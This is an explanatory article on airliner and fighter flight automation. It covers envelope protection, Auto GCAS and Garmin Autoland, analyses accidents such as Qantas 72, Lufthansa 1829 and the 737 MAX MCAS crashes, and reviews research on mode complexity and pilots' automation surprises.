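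On balance, the accident supports having an angle-of-attack limit, but also telling pilots about the other functions that operate with it. Airbus' training did not mention that the aircraft might respond less to the stick in this condition, and the NTSB recommended that Airbus operators teach this to pilots. Knowing about it might have encouraged the captain to keep more speed, though it could not have made the landing easy. In simulator trials, pilots who knew that the engines would fail met the ditching targets only once in 12 attempts.

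### What the accident record can settle

Airbus reports 89 percent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners. But Airbus includes the Boeing 777 and 787 in that generation, so the figure combines aircraft with hard limits and aircraft with soft limits. The figure also reflects other improvements, such as better training and more reliable engines. At most it suggests that some form of envelope protection helps.

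There have been too few accidents to compare the two designs directly. Suppose two equally safe fleets fly the same number of hours and have six loss-of-control accidents between them. Chance alone would split these four to two, or more unevenly, about 69 percent of the time. With so few accidents, a real difference between the designs could easily go undetected.

American safety planners did not choose between limits that pilots can override and limits that they cannot. The Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Flight Envelope Protection in New Airplane Designs* (2003) calls for protection against stalls, steep banks and uneven thrust "using hard or soft limits". The FAA's 2023 conditions likewise allow both kinds, provided that neither interferes with emergency manoeuvres. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union with good reason to defend its members' authority, submitted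 the only comment on those conditions and supported them.

### A fighter that pulls out of its own dive

Envelope protection limits the pilot's commands, whereas the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the aircraft itself for a few seconds. The F-16 has the system, and the F-35 has had it since 2019. Ground collisions account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75 percent of pilot deaths, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. Many of those pilots were distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

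The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. It also uses the aircraft's performance to calculate whether an escape would still succeed. According to Air Combat Command, the system first prompts the pilot and, if the pilot does nothing, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls 5 g, and returns control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that this maneuver happens at the last possible instant.

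For example, a fighter diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots can level off within about 730 feet of height with a steady 5 g pull, ignoring changes in speed. If rolling upright and building up the load take another 1.5 seconds, the aircraft loses 630 feet more. The computer can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 1,400 feet above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the position. A pilot who is diving on purpose will normally have pulled out before then, so the system does not need to act.

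The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid the collision. Collision avoidance comes last because if the system fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than without it. A sudden 5 g pull at the wrong moment, perhaps towards another aircraft in the formation, could cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. Pilots who had been through a few needless recoveries would also switch the system off and lose its protection.

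According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, an early test team let pilots override the system at all times because they insisted on having the final authority. Extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots then "changed that attitude". Lockheed Martin says the system in service does have an override. But a disoriented pilot may pull firmly in the wrong direction, and an unconscious one may slump against the stick. If the override requires a separate, deliberate action, neither movement is treated as a decision to use it.

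*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported that the system had made four confirmed saves by September 2016. In the fourth, a student in the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out during a hard turn. The load reached up to 8.4 g, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). The aircraft went into a steep dive, and the system recovered it. The benefit is hard to dispute in a case like this, because no one else was flying the aircraft.

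A related function lets pilots call for the recovery themselves. Lemoine, who has flown the F-16, explains that a pilot who realises he no longer knows which way is up can use it to level the aircraft. False alarms aren't a concern with this function because the pilot decides that the computer should take over.

NLR reports that engineers see no reason airliners could not have a similar system. But an airliner limited to 2.5 g would need about 1,900 feet for a pull-out that the fighter completes in 730 feet, and it rolls more slowly. The computer would have to act earlier, when the pilots might still be about to correct the path themselves. That makes needless takeovers more likely, and a sudden 2.5 g pull could injure anyone standing in the cabin.

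### The first emergency landing by Autoland

Garmin's Autoland, for small aircraft, takes over for much longer. It chooses an airport, flies there, talks to air traffic control in a synthetic voice and lands. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses. It can also start by itself, for instance after a loss of cabin pressure. A pilot can cancel it by pressing the ordinary autopilot disconnect button.

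Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Both pilots put on their oxygen masks. When the cabin pressure had fallen too far, the emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

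Neither pilot was incapacitated, and they could have taken over at any time. AVweb's headline, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, is misleading, since the crew decided only to leave the system on. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, called this "conservative judgment". According to FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, the pilots chose to monitor the system because the flying conditions were complex.

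That explanation comes from the operator, which has an interest in making the decision look good, but the decision is easy to defend. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement before a person notices, so pilots who have just lost cabin pressure have reason to doubt their own performance. This is also why it makes sense for the system to start before they pass out.

It did, however, give air traffic control false information. King Air Magazine quotes the automatic radio call, which announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The FAA told ABC News that the pilot had lost communication with controllers. Controllers had to plan for an aircraft that nobody could fly, when two pilots were watching the instruments. It would have been more accurate to report that the system had engaged after a loss of pressure and that the crew's condition was unknown.

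### What makes a takeover acceptable

A takeover is easiest to accept if it comes late, rarely happens by mistake, and leaves the pilot an obvious way to cancel it. A system that is weak on one of these can sometimes make up for it on another. Autoland took over above Colorado while both pilots could still fly, so it did not act late. But they had many minutes to press a familiar button, and a needless activation would have caused little more than a diversion and some disruption at the airport. A pilot has hardly any time to cancel an Auto GCAS recovery, so its designers had to make it act as late and as rarely as possible.

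Airbus' hard limits are well timed, since crews don't encounter them in normal operations. They are much harder to cancel, because pulling harder on the stick has no further effect and the pilot has to use the switches for the air data computers. That is tolerable as long as the limits almost never act by mistake, which depends on the sensors that measure the airflow.

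## When flight control computers act on false data

Disconnecting the autopilot may not stop a command based on a false reading, because the flight control computers beneath it keep running. On an Airbus, the envelope protection can issue such a command. The Boeing 737 MAX has conventional pitch controls, but one of its functions can trim the nose down without the autopilot. Disconnecting the autopilot may even activate such a function, because some work only in manual flight.

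### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet. At 04:40:26 UTC, one of its three air data computers, each housed in a unit with inertial sensors, began mixing false values into its output. The unit was probably labelling values of one quantity as another, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB. The false values came in short spikes, and the unit did not flag them as invalid.

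The flight control computers compared the three measurements of angle of attack 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected its source for the rest of the flight. For most quantities, they used the middle value in their calculations. For angle of attack, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast that average could change, because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong by a similar amount, which makes the correct sensor on the left look faulty.

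A further rule dealt with spikes. If sensor 1 or 2 jumped away from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next average as it stood, without comparing the sensors again or limiting the change. A single short spike would be over by then, but on Flight 72 another spike was in progress at that moment. Airbus reconstructed the sequence in a simulation:

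| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds later, during another spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 0.4 seconds after that | Back to normal | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The limit on the rate of change, which normally kept false values out, now slowed the return to the true one.

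An actual angle of attack of 26 degrees would have stalled the wing, so two functions pushed the nose down. The angle-of-attack protection moved the elevator by 4 degrees, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but it had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The load fell to −0.80 g near the middle of the aircraft and probably beyond −1.2 g at the back of the cabin. The aircraft lost only about 150 feet before it began to respond, but at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, less sharply, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

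The crew had two minutes between the start of the fault and the first pitch-down. The autopilot disconnected almost immediately. The captain's speed and altitude readings fluctuated, brief stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and a stream of caution messages appeared. One message correctly reported a fault in the inertial half of the box, but none reported a fault in the air data half, and nothing suggested that the flight controls might be affected.

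The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the faulty air data computer, and the ATSB considers it unreasonable to have expected them to do so. The same computer had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006. The crew on that flight switched it off, but only after 30 minutes, when they noticed an intermittent fault light. Mechanics tested the computer, found no further problem and left it in service.

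The spare flight control computers didn't solve the problem either. Each computer has two channels that check each other, and during both pitch-downs these checks detected a mismatch and control passed to another computer. But the replacement ran the same filter on the same data. During the second pitch-down, the accumulated faults put the aircraft into alternate law, which switched off the angle-of-attack protection but not the other nose-down function.

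Within about a week, Airbus issued a procedure requiring the crew to switch off the air data half of a box if the inertial half failed. On 27 December 2008, another Qantas A330 developed the same fault, and its crew switched off the air data computer after 28 seconds. The aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added a check that rejects a sensor whose readings oscillate.

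The ATSB points out that the accident was within the certification limits. It was the only such case in more than 28 million flight hours, and it counted as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" because the software had safeguards against a similar pitch-down near the ground. But a single event is weak evidence of the true rate, and neither Airbus nor the maker of the box had foreseen this kind of failure when they assessed their designs.

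### Lufthansa 1829

Airbus had foreseen a different weakness in the A330's filter. If two angle-of-attack readings were wrong by a similar amount at the same time, the computers would reject the correct third reading and use the two wrong ones. ATSB reports that Airbus considered such a double failure extremely improbable. But the sensors are all exposed to the same weather, as the Pitot probes on Air France 447 were. EASA's *EAD 2012-0264-E* (2012) describes an A330 on which every angle-of-attack sensor became blocked during a climb, which triggered the protection as the aircraft gained speed.

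On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigator, they read about 4.5 degrees from 19,500 feet onwards. The third sensor still worked.

At first the frozen reading did no harm, because the protection activated only at larger angles. But the activation threshold falls as the Mach number rises. As the A321 accelerated, the threshold fell below the frozen reading, reaching 4.2 degrees at Mach 0.675.

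The autopilot was still flying normally, since it disconnects by itself only when the measured angle is one degree above the threshold. The commander noticed that the band marking the protection on the speed scale was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate, then disconnected the autopilot and briefly lowered the nose. Disconnecting the autopilot activated the protection, although the co-pilot's actions looked like a sensible response to a shrinking margin above the stall. The nose dropped to 3.5 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft descended at about 4,000 feet per minute while the co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled it all the way back. The aircraft levelled off near 27,000 feet, almost 4,000 feet lower than before.

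Pulling the stick fully back stopped this descent, but it might not stop every similar one. With the protection active, the stick selects an angle of attack between the threshold and the maximum, and the computers lower the nose if the measured angle is higher than the selected one. At Mach 0.675, the available range was 4.2 to 5.8 degrees. If the selected angle rises evenly with stick movement, about a fifth of a full pull would have matched the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees.

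By Mach 0.79, the commander had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to fly level. If the aircraft had gone faster, the maximum could have fallen below the frozen reading, leaving no stick position that would stop the descent. A descent also tends to increase speed, which makes the problem worse. Airbus later warned operators that even full back-stick might not be enough.

No checklist covered the situation. The pilots verified their airspeed from tables of pitch and thrust, reset two computers without success, and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. On the technicians' suggestion, they switched off air data computer 3, the only one with a correct angle of attack. That changed nothing, so they switched it back on. The technicians then realised that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen and suggested that switching off air data computer 2 alone might be enough.

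The crew did this at 08:59, about 55 minutes after disconnecting the autopilot. The aircraft changed to alternate law, the protection stopped, and the automatic trim and autopilot worked again. The flight control computers had already rejected number 3 because its data didn't match the frozen pair's, so one switch was enough.

In December 2014, Airbus published a procedure for switching off two of the three air data computers. EASA made it mandatory the next day with an emergency directive and required airlines to inform their crews before the next flight. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) then superseded that directive and required the sensors to be replaced. The US Department of Transportation published a similar rule, which also required inspections and heating tests.

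### MCAS and the 737 MAX

On the original 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time and did not compare their readings. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the controls too light at high angles of attack. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS responded to a high reading by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

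Each MCAS command could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The pilot could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after the pilot released them if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. In a real approach to a stall, the angle would normally have fallen by then. But a faulty sensor could keep reading high for the whole flight, so MCAS could keep repeating its command. If the pilot reversed only part of each movement, the aircraft ended up further out of trim every time.

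On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX left Bali with a recently fitted left-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker activated and MCAS repeatedly trimmed nose-down. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches between the seats and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. Afterwards they logged the disagreeing speeds and altitudes, but KNKT noted in its 2019 final report that the log did not mention the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches.

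The next morning, the same aircraft flew as Flight 610 with another crew. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the co-pilot, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that crews would treat a malfunction as runaway trim, for which they already had a checklist. But the trim moved, stopped and moved again, unlike in a typical runaway, and the false angle of attack also set off the stick shaker and affected the captain's speed and altitude readings. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stops the electric trim from running nose-down. Boeing had disabled that safeguard for MCAS because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back. An alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors was intended as standard equipment but worked only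 on aircraft with an optional display.

After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the FAA told crews to use the runaway-trim checklist. On 10 March 2019, the left-hand sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report of April 2019 shows how the trim moved. One unit of trim is one degree of tail movement, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

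| Time (UTC) | Event | Trim in units |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS command, about five seconds after the autopilot disengaged | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| Shortly afterwards | Pilot trims nose-up | 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Second MCAS command | Down to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Pilots trim nose-up | 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | Crew call for the cutout switches | No response to the next MCAS command |
| 05:43:11 | Two brief nose-up inputs on the trim switches | 2.1 to 2.3 |
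| 05:43:20 | Last MCAS command | Down to 1.0 |

The crew called for the cutout switches, the correct ones, within about 35 seconds of the first command. But on the MAX, these switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim, which left only a hand-turned wheel connected to the tail by cables. Thrust was still at the takeoff setting, and the right-hand speed display soon showed 360 to 375 knots. Air loads grow with the square of speed, so they were more than twice as high as at 250 knots. The pilots were also pulling on the column, which deflected the elevator and made the tail still harder to move. The co-pilot tried the trim wheel and reported that it was not working.

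The later trim movements indicate that the crew had turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS then trimmed nose-down again. All 157 people on board died.

Investigators disagree about the crew's part. In its 2022 comments on the Ethiopian final report, the NTSB accepted MCAS as a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. Reducing thrust and trimming further nose-up before using the cutout would probably have helped a great deal. But the instructions issued after the Lion Air crash said that pilots could use the electric trim first, not that they had to. The crew were also close to the ground and dealing with a stick shaker and conflicting speed readings. Recovery was possible, as the NTSB argued, but that doesn't make the hand wheel a dependable backup.

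The NTSB criticised how Boeing and the FAA accounted for pilots' reactions. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes simulator tests in which Boeing reproduced an unwanted MCAS trim movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it, so the test pilots faced none of the other alerts that failure would produce. Boeing assumed that crews would respond immediately and correctly, but none of the three crews who experienced the failure in flight responded as assumed. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments include all the alerts and indications a failure could produce.

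A US House committee reported in 2020 that certification guidance allowed pilots four seconds to respond. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS could move the tail by about 1 degree in four seconds and by the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

The FAA cleared a redesigned MAX to fly in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The comparison cannot show which reading is correct, but the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. MCAS also acts only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome its trim with the column. Pilots now train for MCAS failures in a simulator. According to the revised checklist, slowing down makes the trim wheel easier to turn, and both pilots can turn it together.

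The alerting rules changed more slowly. A US law of December 2020 required airliners certified after December 2022 to have a system that ranks alerts by urgency and helps crews prioritise them. In December 2022, Congress exempted the MAX versions not yet certified, the 737-7 and 737-10, but required the whole MAX family to have a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have both improvements from one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, and existing aircraft must have them within three years of that date.

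### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down and lost about 100 feet while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. *Gulf Of America, GM*, a copy of the official US account on the independent website NTSB Reports, lists 22 minor injuries among the 124 people on board.

No published account identifies a false sensor reading. The suspected source is one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, which move the control surfaces in response to stick and autopilot commands. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, which records that ELAC 2 had a pitch fault and that the autopilot stayed on. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the autopilot corrected the pitch after about four or five seconds.

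In this case, the autopilot counteracted a disturbance from the layer beneath it. Disconnecting the autopilot would have removed that correction, and the pilots would have had to take over within a few seconds.

The cause has not been established. Airbus found that one type of ELAC, the ELAC B, is vulnerable to solar flares when it runs software version L104. According to initial US information in the BEA notice, the pitch-down probably happened as one ELAC took over from another. The later US account cites an Airbus assessment that the design of the ELAC software may have contributed.

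All three explanations could be true at once. Radiation might have disturbed one computer, another might have taken over, and the software might have failed to prevent an elevator movement in the meantime. But none of these accounts gives direct evidence that radiation affected the JetBlue aircraft's computer. After the Qantas accident, the ATSB also considered whether a high-energy particle triggered the fault, and could neither confirm this nor rule it out. NTSB Reports lists the JetBlue investigation as ongoing, and no final report appears to have been published by early October 2026.

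On 28 November 2025, before the investigation was complete, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify affected ELACs before the next flight. It allowed each aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. According to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 still needed the work when the article appeared.

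Airbus warned that, at worst, an unwanted elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. A new crew procedure would be little help, since the damage might occur before a pilot could reach a switch. This is probably why regulators stopped the affected A320s from carrying passengers, whereas after the Lufthansa incident they had first changed the emergency procedure.

### Which overrides worked

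The Lufthansa crew gave the clearest example of human adaptability. With no procedure for the fault, they kept the aircraft level, tested one explanation after another and, with the technicians' help, eventually found a switch that worked. They could do this only because full back-stick had stopped the descent at 27,000 feet, which gave them almost an hour. The Lion Air crew of 28 October also adapted, finding a way to stop MCAS and complete the flight although they had not been told about the system.

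On Ethiopian 302, the override was largely theoretical. The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but the crew then depended on the trim wheel, which they couldn't use. The override was less clearly theoretical on Lion Air 610, because the same switches had worked on the same aircraft the evening before. The captain also countered MCAS for several minutes with the electric trim. But he didn't know what he was countering, and nothing in the log indicated how the previous crew had stopped it.

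The crew of Qantas 72 had a working override but no reason to use it. The captain showed skill in his prompt, measured response to the pitch-downs and in landing the damaged aircraft safely at Learmonth, a nearby airport in Western Australia. On the JetBlue flight, the autopilot made the correction, so the incident provides little evidence about the pilots' ability to override the computers.

The three flights with faulty Qantas air data units show how much a known procedure can help. In 2006 the crew took 30 minutes to switch off the correct unit, and in October 2008 the crew did not find it in the two minutes before the first pitch-down. In December 2008 the crew had written instructions and took 28 seconds. Pilots and investigators had to learn from the earlier failures before anyone could write those instructions.

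## Why more options make automation harder to follow

The computers on Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX acted on false data. Automation can also surprise a crew when the sensors are accurate and the software does what its designers intended. In most such cases, the pilots think the automation is in one mode when it is in another, or they know the mode but not everything it does.

### How modes multiply

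Designers add a mode when no existing one can do the job. Vertical speed mode, for example, can't hold a fixed angle to the ground, because the angle changes with the wind and the aircraft's speed even when the rate of climb or descent is constant. So newer airliners also have a flight path angle mode.

Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, traced this growth through successive Boeing airliners. Their lists of modes for vertical flight and speed give these totals, leaving out automatic protections:

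| Aircraft | Modes (n) | Possible transitions, n(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 727 (1964) | 4 | 12 |
| 747 (1973) | 10 | 90 |
| 757 (1983) | 16 | 240 |

The last column gives the number of possible transitions, n(n − 1), because the automation could in principle change from any of n modes to any of the other n − 1. Between the 727 and the 757, the number of modes grew fourfold and the number of possible transitions twentyfold. A seventeenth mode would add 32 more transitions.

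Real aircraft allow far fewer transitions between modes. Some modes control only the engines and run alongside a mode that controls pitch, so the automation never changes from one to the other. Others belong to different parts of a flight, such as the takeoff and the landing flare. Designers also block some transitions so that a crew can't leave an automatic approach by accident.

Crews use even fewer mode transitions. Vakil and Hansman reproduce a table of the transitions that the researcher Asaf Degani recorded on scheduled 757 flights, and large parts of it are empty. Pilots have had little chance to learn the transitions that almost never happen, and some of these, such as the change to go-around mode, come at bad moments.

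Transitions also differ in how much a pilot has to know to predict them. In a commanded transition, the pilot presses a button and the mode changes at once. An armed transition, such as the change to altitude capture near the end of a climb, also requires a later condition to be met. An uncommanded transition happens without any action from the pilot.

Vakil and Hansman compared transitions using cyclomatic complexity, a measure from computer science that counts the independent paths through a program. Switching from the programmed route to a heading set on the dial scores 2, while the transition from flight level change to altitude hold, which ends an ordinary climb, scores 5. They also surveyed pilots online, and the transitions that pilots found most complicated had high scores. The 93 pilots who answered chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but the result suggests that conditions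 and exceptions matter as well as the number of modes.

### The price of flexibility

David Woods, who studies how people work with complex technology, called this problem "the price of flexibility" in a 1993 paper of that name. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, apply the argument to the cockpit, where they count at least five automatic methods of changing altitude. The choice is useful because a method that suits a long descent from cruise may be too slow to set up near an airport. But the pilot has to learn what each method does and when to use it, switch smoothly between them, and keep track of which one is active.

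Pilots avoid some of this work by relying on a few familiar modes. But the automation can still enter one of the others by itself, or a pilot can select one by accident, leaving the crew in a mode they know less well.

Much of this work falls in the busiest parts of a flight, such as a descent, when air traffic controllers change the route, speed and altitude. Each change may require a new mode or new keyboard entries. Earl Wiener, another researcher on cockpit automation, called equipment that adds work at the busiest times "clumsy automation".

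Woods and Sarter find surprises most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without a command just before, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and the cockpit gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flies through an altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to correct it.

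A 737 pilot reported to Sarter and Woods how one outdated altitude setting led to larger problems. The crew had programmed the flight management system for a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without updating the cruise altitude in the system. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before they worked out why. Once they started the descent, the automation made the aircraft dive at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path. The speed rose to the limit, and the descent set off an alert at air traffic control.

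Experience does not always fill such gaps, and it can create them. Vakil and Hansman describe Denis Javaux's theory that pilots gradually drop a condition from their mental model if it is nearly always met. On the 737, a programmed descent begins only if the crew has set a lower altitude on the dial panel. Since crews nearly always do this in time, a pilot can come to believe that the aircraft will descend whenever it reaches the right point, which it won't do if the crew forgets to set the altitude.

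### Mode errors and indirect mode changes

A mode error happens when a pilot does something that would be right in one mode while the automation is in another. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots enter vertical speed and flight path angle through the same window, where a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees. At 150 knots over the ground, a 2.5-degree descent is about 660 feet per minute, so a pilot who intends that angle but is in vertical speed mode will descend nearly four times too fast. French investigators considered this kind of confusion a likely explanation for the crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people.

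In an indirect mode change, the automation changes mode because of its own logic, the flight conditions, or a pilot's input meant to do something else. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Indian Airlines A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft entered open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the elevator controls speed. A pilot could select this mode directly by setting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. It also engaged if the pilot pulled the speed knob while the aircraft was in a mode for expedited climbs and descents, or selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target.

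In their account, the last of these contributed to the accident. The pilot probably did not realise how close the aircraft was to its old target, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or to look for one on the display. With the engines at idle, the aircraft could hold its speed only by descending steeply. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late for the engines to regain power.

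Some indirect mode changes are meant to prevent accidents. If a 737 pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the autopilot switches to flight level change mode to keep the airspeed from falling too low. But the rate of climb can then change dramatically without any action by the crew. Of the reports that Sarter and Woods collected, 28 concerned uncommanded changes, most often this switch.

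### What Sarter and Woods found

Those reports came from a survey of Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. It followed up Wiener's study of Boeing 757 pilots and their automation. After more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 percent of Wiener's pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent said there were modes and features they did not understand. The 737 pilots gave broadly similar ratings, but Sarter and Woods also asked them to describe what had surprised them.

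The questionnaire went to 887 pilots, and 135 replied. Programmed descents caused the most trouble. Pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not tell whether the aircraft was following it. Ten pilots complained that there were too many ways to do the same task. A further 54 reports concerned rejected keyboard entries. These occurred because three slightly different versions of the software were in service at the same time, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another.

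Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered routine tasks, but in the last sessions they still struggled with the same things as the experienced pilots in the survey. Some could describe how the autothrottle behaved in a normal takeoff but couldn't apply that to an aborted one.

For the simulator experiment, Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots, 14 of them with considerable experience on the 737-300 and six about to finish part of their training. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles towards San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both co-pilot and air traffic controller. The researchers had planned the flight around the problems from the earlier studies. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route or building a holding pattern. The results were much worse when the questions concerned unusual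 situations or what the automation would do next:

| Task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Say how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 included disconnecting the autothrottle without prompting |
| Name the ways to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the radio beams | 3 named all three; 7 knew none |
| Predict the autothrottle's two main indications during takeoff | 5 named both |
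| Say when go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew the height |
| Explain how a programmed path descent controls speed | 9 knew |

The aborted takeoff is the most worrying case. Below 64 knots, the 737's autothrottle drives the thrust levers to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they advance again. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three realised their mistake, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand. Of the four who got it right, one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure.

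Many pilots also overestimated their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods think pilots can stay unaware of such gaps for years, because they can work around them with familiar modes and rarely face situations that would expose them.

The experiment showed that trained pilots did not fully understand their automation. It had no comparison group flying a simpler aircraft, so it could not show how much of this was due to the number of modes. The pilots were also paid volunteers, and many of the results are answers to spoken questions, not actions in an emergency.

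In later work, published in 1997 and 2000, Sarter and Woods studied the A320, which can do more without instructions from the crew. They collected surprises from A320 pilots and then observed crews flying complete missions in a simulator. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, but crews had more opportunities to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. This fits Sarter and Woods's earlier argument that a confused operator has to press something to cause trouble when a machine only responds to commands, but can cause trouble by doing nothing when the machine carries out long sequences by itself.

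### How often surprises happen

The best figures on how often automation surprises occur come from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots that Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts published in 2017. The pilots reported an average of about three surprises a year. The surprise put the aircraft into an undesired state in fewer than one in ten of the cases they described. At that rate, a pilot would have such an event at most about once every three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, during duty periods longer than eight hours, and in more complex modes. The last finding is some of the most direct evidence for the trade-off.

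Incident reports show what kinds of problems occur, but not how often. Vakil and Hansman describe a review of 184 reports about cockpit automation that crews sent to a confidential US reporting system between 1990 and 1994. The most common categories included programming errors, problems with mode transitions and insufficient understanding of the automation. About 63 percent of the reports involved altitude or speed. Reporting bias may explain part of that share, since air traffic control radar measures altitude more precisely than position, and crews have more reason to file a report when they know a controller has seen their mistake.

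All of these sources miss some surprises. Only 15 percent of the pilots Sarter and Woods wrote to replied, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to answer. The Dutch survey used a representative sample but relied on memory. No survey can count the times a crew never noticed a wrong mode because it had no effect, or include pilots who noticed too late and died in the crash. Most surprises are evidently harmless, but the surveys don't measure how close the harmless ones came to being serious.

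### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board was approaching Amsterdam on autopilot. When the plane was at about 1,950 feet, its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, was reading −8 feet. The autothrottle used this reading. Because the wheels were down and the flaps were out, the false height met the conditions for the last seconds of a landing, so the autothrottle pulled the thrust levers back to idle and kept them there.

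The mode display correctly showed RETARD for the autothrottle, but the 737 also shows this word in some ordinary descents, while the autothrottle is reducing thrust to idle. According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 final report, idle thrust seemed normal at first. Controllers had turned the aircraft onto the final approach while it was still above the glide slope, the radio beam that guides it down, so the crew needed to lose both height and speed.

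The crew had selected 144 knots and evidently believed that the automation would hold this speed, but the speed dropped below 144 knots at about 750 feet and kept falling. The autopilot used the other radio altimeter, which worked, and kept raising the nose to follow the glide slope. All three pilots were busy with the landing checklist, which they were completing late. None of the information available to them linked a faulty left radio altimeter to the autothrottle.

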